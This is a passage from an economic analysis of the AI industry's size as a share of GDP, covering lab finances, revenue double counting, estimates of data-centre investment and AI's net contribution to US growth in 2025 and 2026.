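The net loss is a poor guide even to how Anthropic's business is doing. It shrank from $66.3 billion in the second quarter to $23.3 billion in the third, while the company's operating result fell from a profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

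### OpenAI's costs in 2025

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of about $34 billion. Cape Fear Advisors took these figures from the journalist Ed Zitron, who reported them from OpenAI's audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them. Close to half of the costs, about $17 billion, were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing and one of its investors.

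OpenAI therefore paid Microsoft about $4 billion more than it received from all its customers. Its value added was negative before counting research as investment, and subtracting its other purchases would lower it further. Counting research at cost could well make it positive, depending on how much of the $34 billion went into research.

OpenAI's spending per dollar of revenue looks much higher than Anthropic's mostly because the figures come from different years. OpenAI spent $2.60 for every dollar of revenue in 2025, and Anthropic spent $1.03 in the third quarter of 2026. In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had an operating loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $2.5 billion, so it spent about $3 for every dollar of revenue, slightly more than OpenAI did that year.

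A lab with negative value added doesn't necessarily make GDP smaller. The $17 billion was revenue for Microsoft, which produced the computing, so its value added has to be considered together with OpenAI's. Some of the money also moved in a circle, since OpenAI's investors Microsoft and SoftBank supplied about 9% of its revenue. GDP excludes the investments themselves, because buying shares is a financial transaction. It does include the computing that the investments pay for, as part of the price of OpenAI's services or as research. But the labs can buy that much computing only while investors are willing to cover their losses.

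### One payment and several revenues

Companies in the same supply chain often count the same money as revenue. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* gives the example of a customer who pays $100 for Cursor, an application that helps people write software. Cursor pays about $60 to OpenAI or Anthropic to use their models. About $30 then goes to a cloud company for computing.

| Company | Revenue | Paid to the next company | Kept |
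| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application maker | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| AI lab | $60 | $30 | $30 |
| Cloud company | $30 | | $30 |
| Total | $190 | $90 | $100 |

The three companies report a total of $190 in revenue, but the customer spent only $100. The size of this overcount depends on how the work is divided among companies. If Cursor and the lab merged, their combined revenue from this customer would be $100, and the total would fall to $130 without any change in what the customer got.

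Chips complicate the example because they count as investment. If the cloud company spends $20 on chips, total revenue rises to $210, and GDP includes the chip maker's $20 on top of the $100 unless the chips are imported. Over the following years, part of what customers pay for AI will cover the cost of chips that GDP already included when the cloud company bought them. Net domestic product removes this overlap by subtracting depreciation, but people usually quote GDP.

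In early 2026 chip sales were much larger than customers' spending on AI. The economist DeLong, in *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, reproduced estimates of who kept the $30 billion that customers spent on generative AI in the first quarter:

| | Kept | Share of customer spending |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application makers | $2.5 billion | 8% |
| Model developers | $5 billion | 17% |
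| Data-centre operators | $22.5 billion | 75% |

Data-centre operators kept a much larger share of the average dollar than in the Cursor example. One likely reason is that many customers pay a lab directly, with no application maker in between.

In the same quarter, Nvidia sold $81.6 billion of chips and other chip designers sold about $15 billion. Their combined sales were more than three times what customers spent on AI, so most of the money for the chips must have come from the buyers' other income, borrowing and investors. The designers paid about $22 billion to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips, leaving about $75 billion. They also bought memory and other parts, so their value added was lower. At an annual rate, $75 billion a quarter is about 0.9% of US GDP. Including the chip designers therefore changes the size of "the AI industry" more than any adjustment to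 Anthropic's accounts would.

### Exponential View's industry total

Exponential View estimated that customers spent $110 billion on generative AI in the twelve months to about June 2026, and that by then they were spending at a rate of $175 billion a year. According to Business Engineer, Exponential View avoided double-counting by building income and cash-flow statements for every major company and crediting each layer of the supply chain only with what it added. The AI Daily Brief reported that the estimate draws on more than 1,000 companies and gives more weight to sources that Exponential View trusted more.

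| | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of world GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twelve months to June 2026 | $110 billion | 0.35% | 0.09% |
| Annual rate in June 2026 | $175 billion | 0.54% | 0.14% |

At $175 billion a year, the industry takes in a billion dollars about every two days, compared with every 180 days in 2023. But Exponential View concluded in its own report that AI revenue is "still a rounding error" against GDP.

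The $175 billion total covers applications, model developers (including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok) and the data centres that run the models. It approximates those businesses' combined value added from their sales, but is a little too high because they buy electricity, building maintenance and legal advice from companies outside the industry. It also leaves out the chip designers' value added and any training that customers' payments don't cover. Like the labs' revenue, it includes sales to customers worldwide.

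Other published totals differ mostly because they measure different things. Dubach compared several of them in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*. The investment firm Menlo Ventures surveyed 495 technology decision-makers at US companies and estimated $37 billion for 2025, or 0.12% of US GDP. That figure excludes consumers and foreign customers, and it depends on what the buyers classified as generative AI. Adding up the run rates of 68 vendors gives $100–135 billion. Dubach could support only $63.2 billion of revenue with regulatory filings or dollar figures from executives.

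Exponential View's figure is also several months old. Judging by figures for March and August, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined run rate of roughly $90 billion at the end of June, and it had reached $131 billion by late autumn. Adding only that increase to Exponential View's June total gives about $215 billion a year, or 0.65% of US GDP and 0.17% of world GDP. This excludes any growth at other AI companies since June.

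## AI data-centre investment as a share of US GDP

Companies invested about 0.8% of US GDP in AI-related computing in the first quarter of 2026, or roughly $260 billion at an annual rate. This estimate, from Juniewicz's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Epoch AI, June 2026), covers private spending within the United States on data-centre buildings, computers and networking equipment. Investment in computing infrastructure of all kinds was about 1.5% of GDP, up from an average of about 0.7% in 2015–2022. Other estimates of AI investment are as high as 4% of GDP, mostly because they include more kinds of spending.

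All of these figures measure spending on AI's equipment, most of it imported, and not output that AI produces.

Epoch has published two totals for computing infrastructure as a share of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. Juniewicz's article gives 1.5%, but the one-sentence summary of it in *AI data centers*, a list of Epoch AI's research, gives 1.4%. Both carry the same date, so neither looks like an update of the other, and the gap may be only rounding. The 1.5% figure is the better one to use because the article says the share more than doubled from 0.7%, and 1.4% would be exactly double. Epoch's list still showed no newer estimate in late November.

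### How Epoch AI calculates the share

GDP statistics don't count AI spending separately, so Epoch adds up three kinds of spending. The largest is computers, which Epoch estimates from BEA's figure for private investment in computers and peripheral equipment. That figure includes data-centre servers but also office laptops and printers. Epoch takes this investment as a share of GDP, projects its 2015–2022 trend to the present, and attributes everything above the trend to AI. For example, if the projection were 0.5% of GDP and companies spent 1.1%, Epoch would attribute 0.6% of GDP to AI.

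Epoch takes its figures for buildings from the Census Bureau's monthly survey of construction spending. According to Wolf Street's *Construction Spending on Data Centers, Factories, Powerplants, and Office Buildings* (2026), the data-centre series includes cooling systems and built-in electrical equipment but leaves out servers and racks. Adding it to the computer figures therefore shouldn't count the same machines twice.

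Networking equipment takes more work. Data centres need switches to pass data between servers, but BEA's line for communications equipment mixes them with telephone and office networks. Epoch AI instead starts from the sales of Arista, a company that makes switches. The market research firm IDC estimated that Arista had 19% of the world market for data-centre Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025, and that 91% of Arista's switch revenue came from data centres. This gives

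world market = Arista's switch revenue × 0.91 ÷ 0.19.

Epoch estimates the market at about $36 billion a year, which implies that Arista sold about $7.5 billion of switches. It assigns 70% of the market, or $25 billion, to the United States because the largest cloud companies make roughly that share of their investments there. It then adds Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which do the same job with a different technology. Nvidia doesn't report those sales separately, so Epoch estimates them from another research firm's market-size figures.

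The networking estimate requires the most guesswork, but at $25 billion, or 0.08% of GDP, it has little effect on the total. If Arista's true market share were 15% instead of 19%, the US figure would rise to $32 billion, adding about 0.02% of GDP. Construction was probably between 0.13% and 0.2% of GDP. That leaves more than 0.5% for computers above trend, or around two-thirds of Epoch's AI estimate.

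### Weak points in the estimate

Most of the 0.8% therefore depends on the trend line, which is a guess about what companies would have spent on computers without AI. Epoch points out that the guess could be wrong in either direction. Ordinary office computing may have grown faster than before, so some of the spending above the trend would be unrelated to AI. Or companies may have put off buying laptops to save money for AI, so the spending above the trend would understate AI investment. If the trend is off by 0.1% of GDP, the AI estimate changes by about $32 billion, or an eighth.

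Some evidence supports the method. Epoch found that growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely follows both net US imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers. Federal Reserve economists who used a similar method found that their results agreed with records of individual data-centre projects. But Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) warned in a later Federal Reserve note, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, that estimates of this kind may become less reliable over time, as other changes affect what companies would have spent without AI. The trend used here ended in 2022, so this risk is greater for estimates of 2027 than for estimates of 2024.

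The construction figures cover every data centre, including those that do non-AI work such as storing bank records or hosting ordinary websites. Epoch subtracts a trend only from the computer figures, so it counts all data-centre construction as part of the AI buildout.

The Census Bureau also seems to have revised the series. In early 2026 the economics newsletter Apricitas (2026) reported that data-centre construction had reached a record annual rate of just over $42 billion. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* (2026) later put spending at $37 billion for the first seven months of 2026, about $9 billion more than a year earlier. Those totals imply annual rates of about $63 billion in 2026 and $48 billion in the same months of 2025. The 2025 rate is higher than the record Apricitas reported, so the earlier figures were probably too low.

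BEA's figures for computers may also be too low. Apricitas notes that official statistics have trouble accounting for computer parts, and The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* argues that they probably miss some of the investment by the five companies building most of the data centres. If so, Epoch's estimate is too low.

Epoch's figures are also nominal, so they rise when equipment becomes more expensive. Epoch says real investment in computers has grown faster than nominal investment because chips and servers keep improving. This was normal for decades, but a chip shortage has changed it. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. Some of the recent increase in spending therefore paid for higher prices rather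 than more computing.

The share is probably well above 0.8% by now. Real investment in information processing equipment, which includes computers, grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter. If real investment in computers grew at the same rate, price increases brought the rise in nominal spending on them to almost 12% within the quarter, while nominal GDP rose about 1.5%.

### Why other estimates are larger

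A lower baseline gives a larger figure. Goldman Sachs tracks AI-related hardware and software in the US national accounts and measures how far spending on them has risen since 2022. Llewellyn-Smith (2026), in *AI productivity boom commences*, reported that the increase had reached $360 billion, or 1.1% of GDP, by the end of 2025. This method attributes the whole increase to AI, including the growth needed just to keep up with GDP. Epoch's trend line removes some of that growth from its figure for computers.

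Other estimates start from what technology companies say they spend. They usually use the capital expenditure of the "hyperscalers", the companies with the largest cloud and data-centre businesses, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In August 2026 analysts expected these companies to spend $794 billion that year. That is about 2.4% of US GDP, but some of the spending is unrelated to AI and some is outside the US.

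Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) tried to correct for this. It subtracted what the hyperscalers had spent in 2022, assuming that nearly all the increase since then went to AI. It added spending by other public companies, foreign companies and important private ones, and removed leases where it could to avoid counting the same equipment for both its owner and its user. It then used the locations of announced projects to divide the spending among countries. This gave about $1 trillion worldwide (0.9% of world GDP) and $581 billion in the United States (1.8% of US GDP). In September, Mint reported a slightly higher Goldman estimate of 1.9%.

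Goldman checked its result against two other methods, one based on the profits of companies that supply the buildout and the other on government investment and trade data. Both also gave just under $600 billion for the United States. That is more than twice Epoch's figure, partly because Goldman's estimate covers all of 2026 and spending was rising quickly. Company accounts can also include land and other purchases that Epoch doesn't count.

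The research firm TS Lombard forecast a similar share. It expected worldwide spending of $800 billion in 2026, with the United States accounting for more than 80% (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). That is at least $640 billion, or about 2% of US GDP. Goldman's figures imply a larger worldwide total, but a US share of only 58%. Because the two forecasts differ on both of these numbers, their agreement on the share of GDP is weaker support for the 2% figure than it seems.

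Including software makes a much bigger difference. Apricitas added up $42 billion of data-centre construction, $270 billion of computers and more than $750 billion of software, and got about 3.5% of GDP. Without software, the same calculation gives about 1%. A growing part of software investment does involve AI, but the total also includes accounting systems, video games and other software that companies would have developed without it. Fortune (2025) reported a higher figure from the economist Jason Furman, who calculated that information processing equipment and software made up 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025. Both figures are sensible measures of technology investment, but they are much too broad to be estimates of AI's share.

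*Data center investment moves macro needle*, an S&P Global analysis by Panday and Gruenwald, included power construction, software, and research and development. It counted only spending above the 2011–2022 trend, and found that this made US GDP about 0.5% larger in the second quarter of 2025. The Overshoot used almost the same baseline but a narrower list of equipment and buildings, and got 0.2–0.3% for the same quarter. The broader list added only 0.2 or 0.3 points because most spending on software and research was in line with its earlier trend.

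| Estimate | Period | What it includes | Share of US GDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Overshoot | Second quarter of 2025 | Data-centre construction, computers and communications equipment, above trend | 0.2–0.3% |
| Panday and Gruenwald | Second quarter of 2025 | Data-centre and power construction, information processing equipment, software, and research and development, above trend | 0.5% |
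| Juniewicz | First quarter of 2026 | Data-centre construction, networking equipment, and computers above trend | 0.8% |
| Goldman's tracker, from Llewellyn-Smith | Fourth quarter of 2025 | AI-related hardware and software, above the 2022 level | 1.1% |
| Goldman Sachs | 2026, forecast | Companies' capital spending, mostly above the 2022 level | 1.8% |
| TS Lombard, from Roeloffs | 2026, forecast | AI and data-centre infrastructure | 2% |
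| Apricitas | Early 2026 | All data-centre construction, computers and software | 3.5% |
| Furman, from Fortune | First half of 2025 | All information processing equipment and software | 4% |

A useful range for AI data-centre investment in 2026 is roughly 0.8% to 2% of US GDP. The lower end is closer to official statistics for the start of the year, and the upper end is closer to what companies planned to spend over the full year.

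### Comparisons with railways and telecoms

Many news reports have called the AI buildout the largest in US history relative to GDP. The main source for this claim is *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a paper for a Brookings Institution conference. It estimates that a data-centre campus drawing one gigawatt of power costs about $41 billion, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. It projects that companies will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, at a cost of about $7.5 trillion. Early spending on projects that finish after 2032 brings the total to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032.

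Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for earlier booms are also annual averages, but they changed noticeably between his March draft and the September version. The September figures come from Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* and CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*.

| Average annual investment, share of US GDP | March draft | September draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
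| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8% | 3.63% |
| Railways, late 19th century | 2.4% | 2.24% |
| Interstate highways, from 1956 | 1.6% | just over 1% |
| Telecoms, from 1996 | 0.8% | just over 1% |

AI ranks first in both drafts, but its figure is a projection, and most of the spending hasn't happened yet. CNA reported that the US had about 57 gigawatts of data-centre capacity installed in September, less than a third of what the projection would add. Goldman's forecasts rise to 2.5% of GDP in 2027 and 2.8% in 2028. If they are right, and 2025 was no higher than 2026, investment would have to average about 5% of GDP from 2029 to 2032 to reach Van Nieuwerburgh's average. Goldman's figures exclude spending at 2022 levels, and including it would narrow the gap a little.

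Van Nieuwerburgh calculated that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032 for investors to get the return they expect. That is 37 times the roughly $100 billion he gave as OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, or 28 times their late-2026 run rate of $131 billion.

Comparisons based on spending so far are less dramatic. Goldman Sachs found that investment in earlier technologies of this kind peaked at 2–5% of GDP, and it puts AI investment in 2026 at 1.8%, just below that range. In an earlier analysis, Goldman calculated that the hyperscalers would have to spend $700 billion in 2026 to match the peak of the telecoms boom in the late 1990s. By August they were on course to spend more than that, but only if their foreign spending is included.

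The consultancy Oxford Economics found in late 2025 that investment in digital technology was as high a share of GDP as at the dot-com peak. Toby Nangle of the *Financial Times* put the AI boom at about 1% of GDP, roughly half the dot-com boom's share and similar to that of the shale oil and gas boom of the mid-2010s. These findings can both be right, because Oxford Economics counted all digital investment, much of which is unrelated to AI.

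AI investment stands out more for how fast it has grown. The asset manager Vanguard compared it with four earlier investment booms by measuring how much each had raised investment's share of GDP since it began. Between its third and fourth years, the AI boom had raised that share by a total of about 1.1 percentage points. The rise was generally steeper than in the earlier booms and faster than Vanguard had forecast in December 2025.

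## How much AI investment added to US growth in 2025 and 2026

Investment in computers, software and data centres accounted for roughly 0.3 percentage points of the US economy's growth of about 2% in 2025, after subtracting imported equipment. Some estimates at the time were much larger, including one that this kind of investment supplied 92% of growth in the first half of the year. Most of the difference comes from whether an estimate subtracts imports. All of the figures include some spending unrelated to AI because the official categories are broad.

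### Furman's calculation for the first half of 2025

In a post on X on 27 September 2025, Jason Furman calculated that investment in information processing equipment and software was only about 4% of GDP in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of GDP growth. Without that investment, he calculated, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1% (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half*).

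According to the official figures at the time, in BEA's *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate), GDP by Industry* (2025), real GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter and rose at a rate of 3.8% in the second, an average of about 1.6%. Equipment and software therefore contributed about 1.5 percentage points, and everything else contributed 0.1.

This kind of subtraction sets one line of the accounts to zero and leaves the others unchanged, so it can be done with any component. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) of the Bank of Italy, reported that consumer spending contributed 0.4 points to growth in the first quarter and 1.7 in the second. That averages just over one point, or about two-thirds of growth. It would therefore be equally correct to say that the economy would have grown at a rate of only 0.5% without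 the increase in consumer spending. The two shares add up to almost 160% because other components pulled the total down.

The 92% share was also high largely because the economy grew slowly in that half-year. If the economy had grown at a 3% rate, the same 1.5 points would have been half of growth. Consumer spending contributed 2.4 points in the third quarter of 2025, far more than technology investment.

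Furman thought the economy would still have grown without the AI boom, because lower interest rates and electricity prices would have helped other sectors. He estimated very roughly that this might have made up for about half of the boom's contribution, which would have put growth at about 0.9% instead of 0.1%. Unlike the 92%, which is simple arithmetic, this estimate is a guess about what would have happened without the boom.

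### Why GDP subtracts imports

Suppose a US company buys a server for $100, and $80 of that pays for foreign parts. Investment rises by $100 and imports rise by $80. Statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP, so it rises by $20. The $20 is what Americans earned by assembling, delivering and selling the server.

| A company buys a $100 server | Investment | Imports subtracted | Effect on GDP |
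| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made entirely in the United States | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| $80 of foreign parts | $100 | $80 | $20 |
| Made entirely abroad | $100 | $100 | $0 |

Buying foreign goods doesn't make the economy smaller, though many readers conclude that it does because news reports often say imports "subtracted" from growth. The $80 of parts is subtracted because it was counted in the $100 of investment but was never US output. The National Association of Manufacturers' *U.S. GDP growth slows to 1.5% annual rate in second quarter* (2026) gives the same explanation for imported goods that end up in consumer spending or company inventories.

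If US factories had made the parts with spare workers and machines, GDP might have risen by the full $100. The gain would have been smaller if they had stopped making something else to do so.

Trade's contribution to growth can also swing widely without growth itself changing much. According to NDTV Profit's *US GDP Grows 4.3% In Third Quarter, Fastest In Two Years* (2025), net exports (exports minus imports) added about 1.6 points in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they subtracted 3.2 points. Growth was almost the same in both quarters because imports made up much more of what Americans bought and stored in 2026.

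Furman's calculation removed the investment but not the imports. In the server example, that means removing the $100 purchase while still subtracting the $80 of imported parts. Removing the whole transaction would lower GDP by $20.

Quarterly estimates can also be wrong if they ignore inventories, the goods that companies have in stock. Suppose a distributor imports a finished $100 server in March and delivers it to a data centre in May. In the first quarter, imports and inventories both rise by $100. In the second, inventories fall by $100 and investment rises by $100. GDP doesn't change in either quarter. But subtracting each quarter's imports from its investment would show AI lowering GDP by $100 in the first quarter and raising it by $100 in the second.

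This probably happened to some extent in early 2025, when companies were stocking up before new tariffs. Carpinelli and colleagues found that computer imports rose at an annual rate of 236% in the first quarter, while investment in computers rose at 104%.

### Estimates after subtracting imports

Carpinelli and colleagues started with the same investment categories as Furman and subtracted imports of computers, peripherals and parts. This lowered technology's contribution to growth in the first quarter of 2025 from more than one percentage point to almost 0.3. The adjusted contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. They estimate that technology accounted for around 20% of growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures give about 15%, and both shares are far below 92%.

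The paper also sums the value added of technology industries, which avoids the import problem because value added already excludes what they buy from abroad. These industries contributed 0.48 points in the first quarter and 0.69 in the second.

| First half of 2025 | Contribution | Share of growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment and software investment, before imports | 1.5 points | 92% |
| Equipment and software investment, minus computer imports | 0.45 points | 28% |
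| Value added of technology industries | 0.6 points | 37% |

The value-added figure is higher partly because it counts the output of existing data centres and technology companies as well as company spending on new equipment. Half of the figure came from computer systems design and related services. That industry does a lot of ordinary IT work for other businesses, so the figure is better evidence about the technology sector than about AI.

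Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve counted a different set of spending: software, data-centre buildings, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. They calculated each category's contribution in the usual way, from its share of GDP and its real growth, then multiplied by four to get an annual rate and added a small correction for compounding.

Soto and colleagues subtract only part of computer imports, because some of the computers go to households and aren't counted as business investment. They don't know the exact split, so they calculate capital goods, such as machinery, as a share of all imports of capital and consumer goods, and apply that share to computers. If the share were 60%, they would subtract $48 for the server's $80 of foreign parts, and its contribution would be $52 instead of $20. This overstates the contribution of data-centre equipment, which households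 don't buy. The method overstates AI's total contribution if businesses buy a larger share of imported computers than of imported goods in general.

Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives the note's figures for two quarters. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the spending added 0.75 percentage points to growth before subtracting imports and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, it added 0.73 points after subtracting imports.

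| Quarter | GDP growth | Before imports | Import offset | After imports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.5% | 0.75 points | −0.61 points | 0.14 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 1.18 points | −0.45 points | 0.73 points |

The contribution before imports rose by 0.43 points between the two quarters, and a smaller deduction for imports added another 0.16. A single quarter is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much AI adds to growth. The average for 2025 is 0.31 points, using the Bank of Italy figures for the first three quarters and the Fed figure for the fourth. This is a rough estimate because the two sources use different methods.

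Revisions to GDP growth are often larger than this. BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026), which lists successive releases, shows the estimate of growth in the fourth quarter of 2025 falling from an initial 1.4% to 0.5%. The estimate for the first quarter of 2026 went from 2.0% to 1.6%, then to 2.1%, then to 2.5%. A contribution of 0.14 points is 10% of growth if growth was 1.4%, and 28% if it was 0.5%.

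BEA figures suggest that hardware accounts for little of the net contribution. *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product* (BEA, 2026) puts the contribution of information processing equipment at 0.37 percentage points in 2025 and 0.09 in 2024, before subtracting imports. BEA also publishes the contribution of final sales of computers, which counts purchases by all US buyers plus exports, minus imports. It ranged from −0.31 to 0.37 points between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, and averaged 0.12. This series excludes inventories, so it is temporarily too low when companies stockpile imported computers.

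Americans write much of their software themselves, so software's share of the net contribution is much larger. But AI is also hardest to identify in software. Counting all software investment as AI gives a sizeable contribution after imports, while counting only servers may give almost none.

### What official statistics may miss

Several forecasters' estimates for 2025 differ from the 0.3-point average. Goldman Sachs estimated in September 2025 that AI had raised true US output by $160 billion since 2022, but that only $45 billion appeared in measured GDP. It later put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth near zero. The investment research company Morningstar estimated a contribution of 0.4 points, or 0.6 with better measurement. Oxford Economics also estimated 0.4 points.

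Goldman's two findings are compatible. If official statistics miss most of what AI adds to growth, its measured contribution can be close to zero even when its true contribution is well above zero. The disagreement about 2025 is therefore partly about how much to trust those statistics.

Carpinelli and colleagues describe some ways the accounts could miss AI output. For example, statisticians might treat server chips as inputs that a company uses up, when they are equipment that lasts for years. The $100 in the server example would then disappear from investment, but customs would still record $80 of imports, so measured GDP would fall by $80 when it should have risen by $20.

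GDP figures may also miss the work of US companies that design chips and have them made abroad, as Nvidia does. Suppose $40 of the $80 spent on imported parts pays for Nvidia's design work. If statisticians subtract the full $80 and record no matching export of US services, measured GDP rises by $20 instead of $60. The $40 is only an illustration, but the real amount could be large because Nvidia earns high profits on its chips.

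These errors would make estimates of AI's contribution too small, while counting all software and computers as AI makes them too large. Nobody has published reliable estimates of both effects for the same period, so the 2025 figure of 0.3 or 0.4 points could be too low or too high. The measurement error would have to be very large for the true figure to be near 1.5 points.

### The third quarter of 2026

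The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, revised up from BEA's first estimate of 3.4%. Investment, consumer spending and government spending all rose, while exports fell and imports rose. The blog Freedom Bunker listed the main components' contributions in the second estimate, which add up to 4.28 points, in line with the 4.3% growth rate. Its import figure also matches the 2.58 points in *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times.

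| Component | Contribution to growth |
| --- | --- |
| Consumer spending | 2.78 points |
| Equipment | about 1.1 points |
| Software | about 0.5 points |
| Other fixed investment | about 0.5 points |
| Inventories | 1.64 points |
| Government spending | 0.97 points |
| Exports | about −0.6 points |
| Imports | −2.58 points |
| Total | 4.3 points |

The figures for equipment and software are estimates. Total fixed investment contributed 2.10 percentage points to GDP growth. Housing subtracted about 0.1 points, so business investment contributed about 2.2. Business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1%, and equipment supplied 8.2 points of that, so equipment added about 2.2 × 8.2 ÷ 16.1, or 1.1 points, to GDP growth. Intellectual property, which includes software and research, supplied 5.2 of the 16.1 points, or about 0.7 points of GDP growth. Software accounted for roughly two-thirds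 of that 0.7 points.

Equipment and software together contributed about 1.6 percentage points, or 37% of growth, before subtracting imports. Equipment also includes vehicles, aircraft and factory machines, but these probably contributed little. The National Memo reported that real spending on equipment other than computers and related products had barely risen in two years.

It is much less clear how much of the 2.58 points of imports to subtract. The National Memo attributed most of the rise in the trade deficit to computer chips and related products but didn't give their share. Michael Waugh, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, found that AI-related products made up 23% of all US imports in 2025, up from 15% in 2023. Their share of the increase in imports may well have been higher. After subtracting imports, equipment and software contributed about 0.9 points if AI-related products accounted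 for a quarter of the 2.58 points, and 0.3 points if they accounted for half.

But some of the imported hardware was probably still in warehouses at the end of September. That hardware would have raised inventories rather than equipment investment, so subtracting it from equipment investment would understate AI's contribution. Wholesalers and manufacturers contributed most to the increase in inventory investment, according to BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). They may have been stocking servers and parts, but the increase could equally have come from medicines or machinery.

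In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), which covers the first estimate, the economist James Hamilton also concluded that AI's contribution was more modest after accounting for imports. He identified inventories as the big difference from the second quarter. Without inventories, the revised growth rate would have been about 2.6%.

Inventories are also unlikely to contribute as much again. They add to growth only when companies build up stocks faster than before. For example, if companies add $50 billion to their stocks in one quarter and $180 billion in the next, the $130 billion difference counts toward growth. If they add another $180 billion in the quarter after that, inventories add nothing to growth.

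The software figure, which is based on the revised price data, is also provisional. The Rio Times noted that the growth rate could change again when BEA publishes its third estimate on 23 December.

### Sales from finished data centres

Building a data centre adds to GDP, and selling computing from it can add more later. Carpinelli and colleagues argued that these sales could soon add about as much as the investment had.

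The paper's argument rests on the price of renting Nvidia's chips in October 2025. A rack of 72 chips cost about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, power supply and cooling. Cloud companies charged between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year to rent one, and running it cost about $0.2 million a year. At those prices, a fully rented rack would pay for itself in five to nine months. The paper estimates a payback time of about a year because large customers get discounts and some chips stand idle or break down.

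If new data centres earn back their cost in a year and sell mostly to final users, each year's investment leads to a similar amount of final sales. The assumption about final users is the weak one. When a business buys AI services as an intermediate input, the purchase raises GDP only if it helps the business produce more or better output. The paper based the assumption on how few ordinary businesses had adopted AI, but businesses are Anthropic's main customers, and its revenue has grown much faster than OpenAI's.

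Training makes the comparison harder because it can count as investment in GDP even if no customer ever pays for the model. A data centre may therefore have strong revenue while the lab renting it relies on investors' money to pay.

Worldwide, customers' spending on AI was less than a third of chip designers' sales in early 2026, so it hadn't yet caught up with investment. That spending has risen a lot since then, and the argument may still turn out to be right over a longer period.

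### Spending out of stock-market gains

Rising share prices can increase GDP indirectly, because households that feel richer may spend more. Suppose enthusiasm about AI raises the value of households' shares by $5 trillion, and households spend three cents of every extra dollar each year. Consumer spending would rise by $150 billion, or about 0.45% of US GDP. GDP would rise by less, because some of that spending would go to imports. The increase would add to growth only once, unless share prices kept rising.

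Several facts about 2026 are consistent with this. Reuters reported that higher-income households were driving most of the growth in consumer spending, after stock-market gains had raised their wealth. The National Memo noted that total wages had risen only 0.6% over the previous year after inflation, while consumer spending was growing at an annual rate of 3.8%, later revised to 4.2%. Stock-market gains are an obvious possible explanation for why spending grew faster than pay.

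However, that compares one strong quarter of spending with a whole year of wages. Consumer spending had grown at only a 0.5% rate in the first quarter, according to NAM. Households also have income other than wages, and they had been saving less, possibly because they felt rich or because prices were rising. Health care accounted for an unusually large share of the growth in spending, and stock-market gains don't explain that well.

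Neither article estimated how much consumption came from AI shares specifically. The effect could easily be as large as the net contribution of AI investment in 2025, since the example above gives 0.45% of GDP from fairly ordinary assumptions, but the evidence for its size is weak. Technology shares fell sharply in November 2026, so spending by wealthier households over the following months should provide better evidence.

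### Investment crowded out elsewhere

AI investment can also reduce other investment by competing for the same workers, materials and loans. The estimates above count AI spending without subtracting any investment it displaced.

The National Memo argues that AI investment is reducing other investment, mostly by competing for workers and equipment. Businesses in several parts of the country reported that they could not find construction workers. Investment in structures other than data centres had been falling since the start of 2025. Higher computer prices also affected companies that had no plans to build AI.

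The shortage of workers and the higher computer prices are the strongest evidence, because they show AI projects and other buyers competing for the same workers and computers. But the article notes that deportations had also reduced the number of construction workers. Spending on other buildings could also have fallen even without AI, for instance because companies needed less office space.

The evidence that AI borrowing raised interest rates is weaker. The yield on ten-year US government bonds had risen by about one percentage point over a year, and many people attributed most of the rise to borrowing for AI. The National Memo questioned this, because investors might instead have expected the Federal Reserve to keep its own rates higher, with inflation well above its 2% target.

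Higher interest rates should hurt housing more than any other sector. Residential construction fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter of 2026, its sixth decline in seven quarters. But most of the increase in mortgage rates came in the two months before the end of October, long after the decline began. AI borrowing is therefore a poor explanation for the decline so far, though it may worsen the decline in the coming quarters.

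Nobody has yet used these observations to estimate how much investment AI displaced. Furman's guess that other sectors would have replaced about half of AI's contribution is probably still the most useful number, though he described it as very rough.

### What a slowdown would subtract

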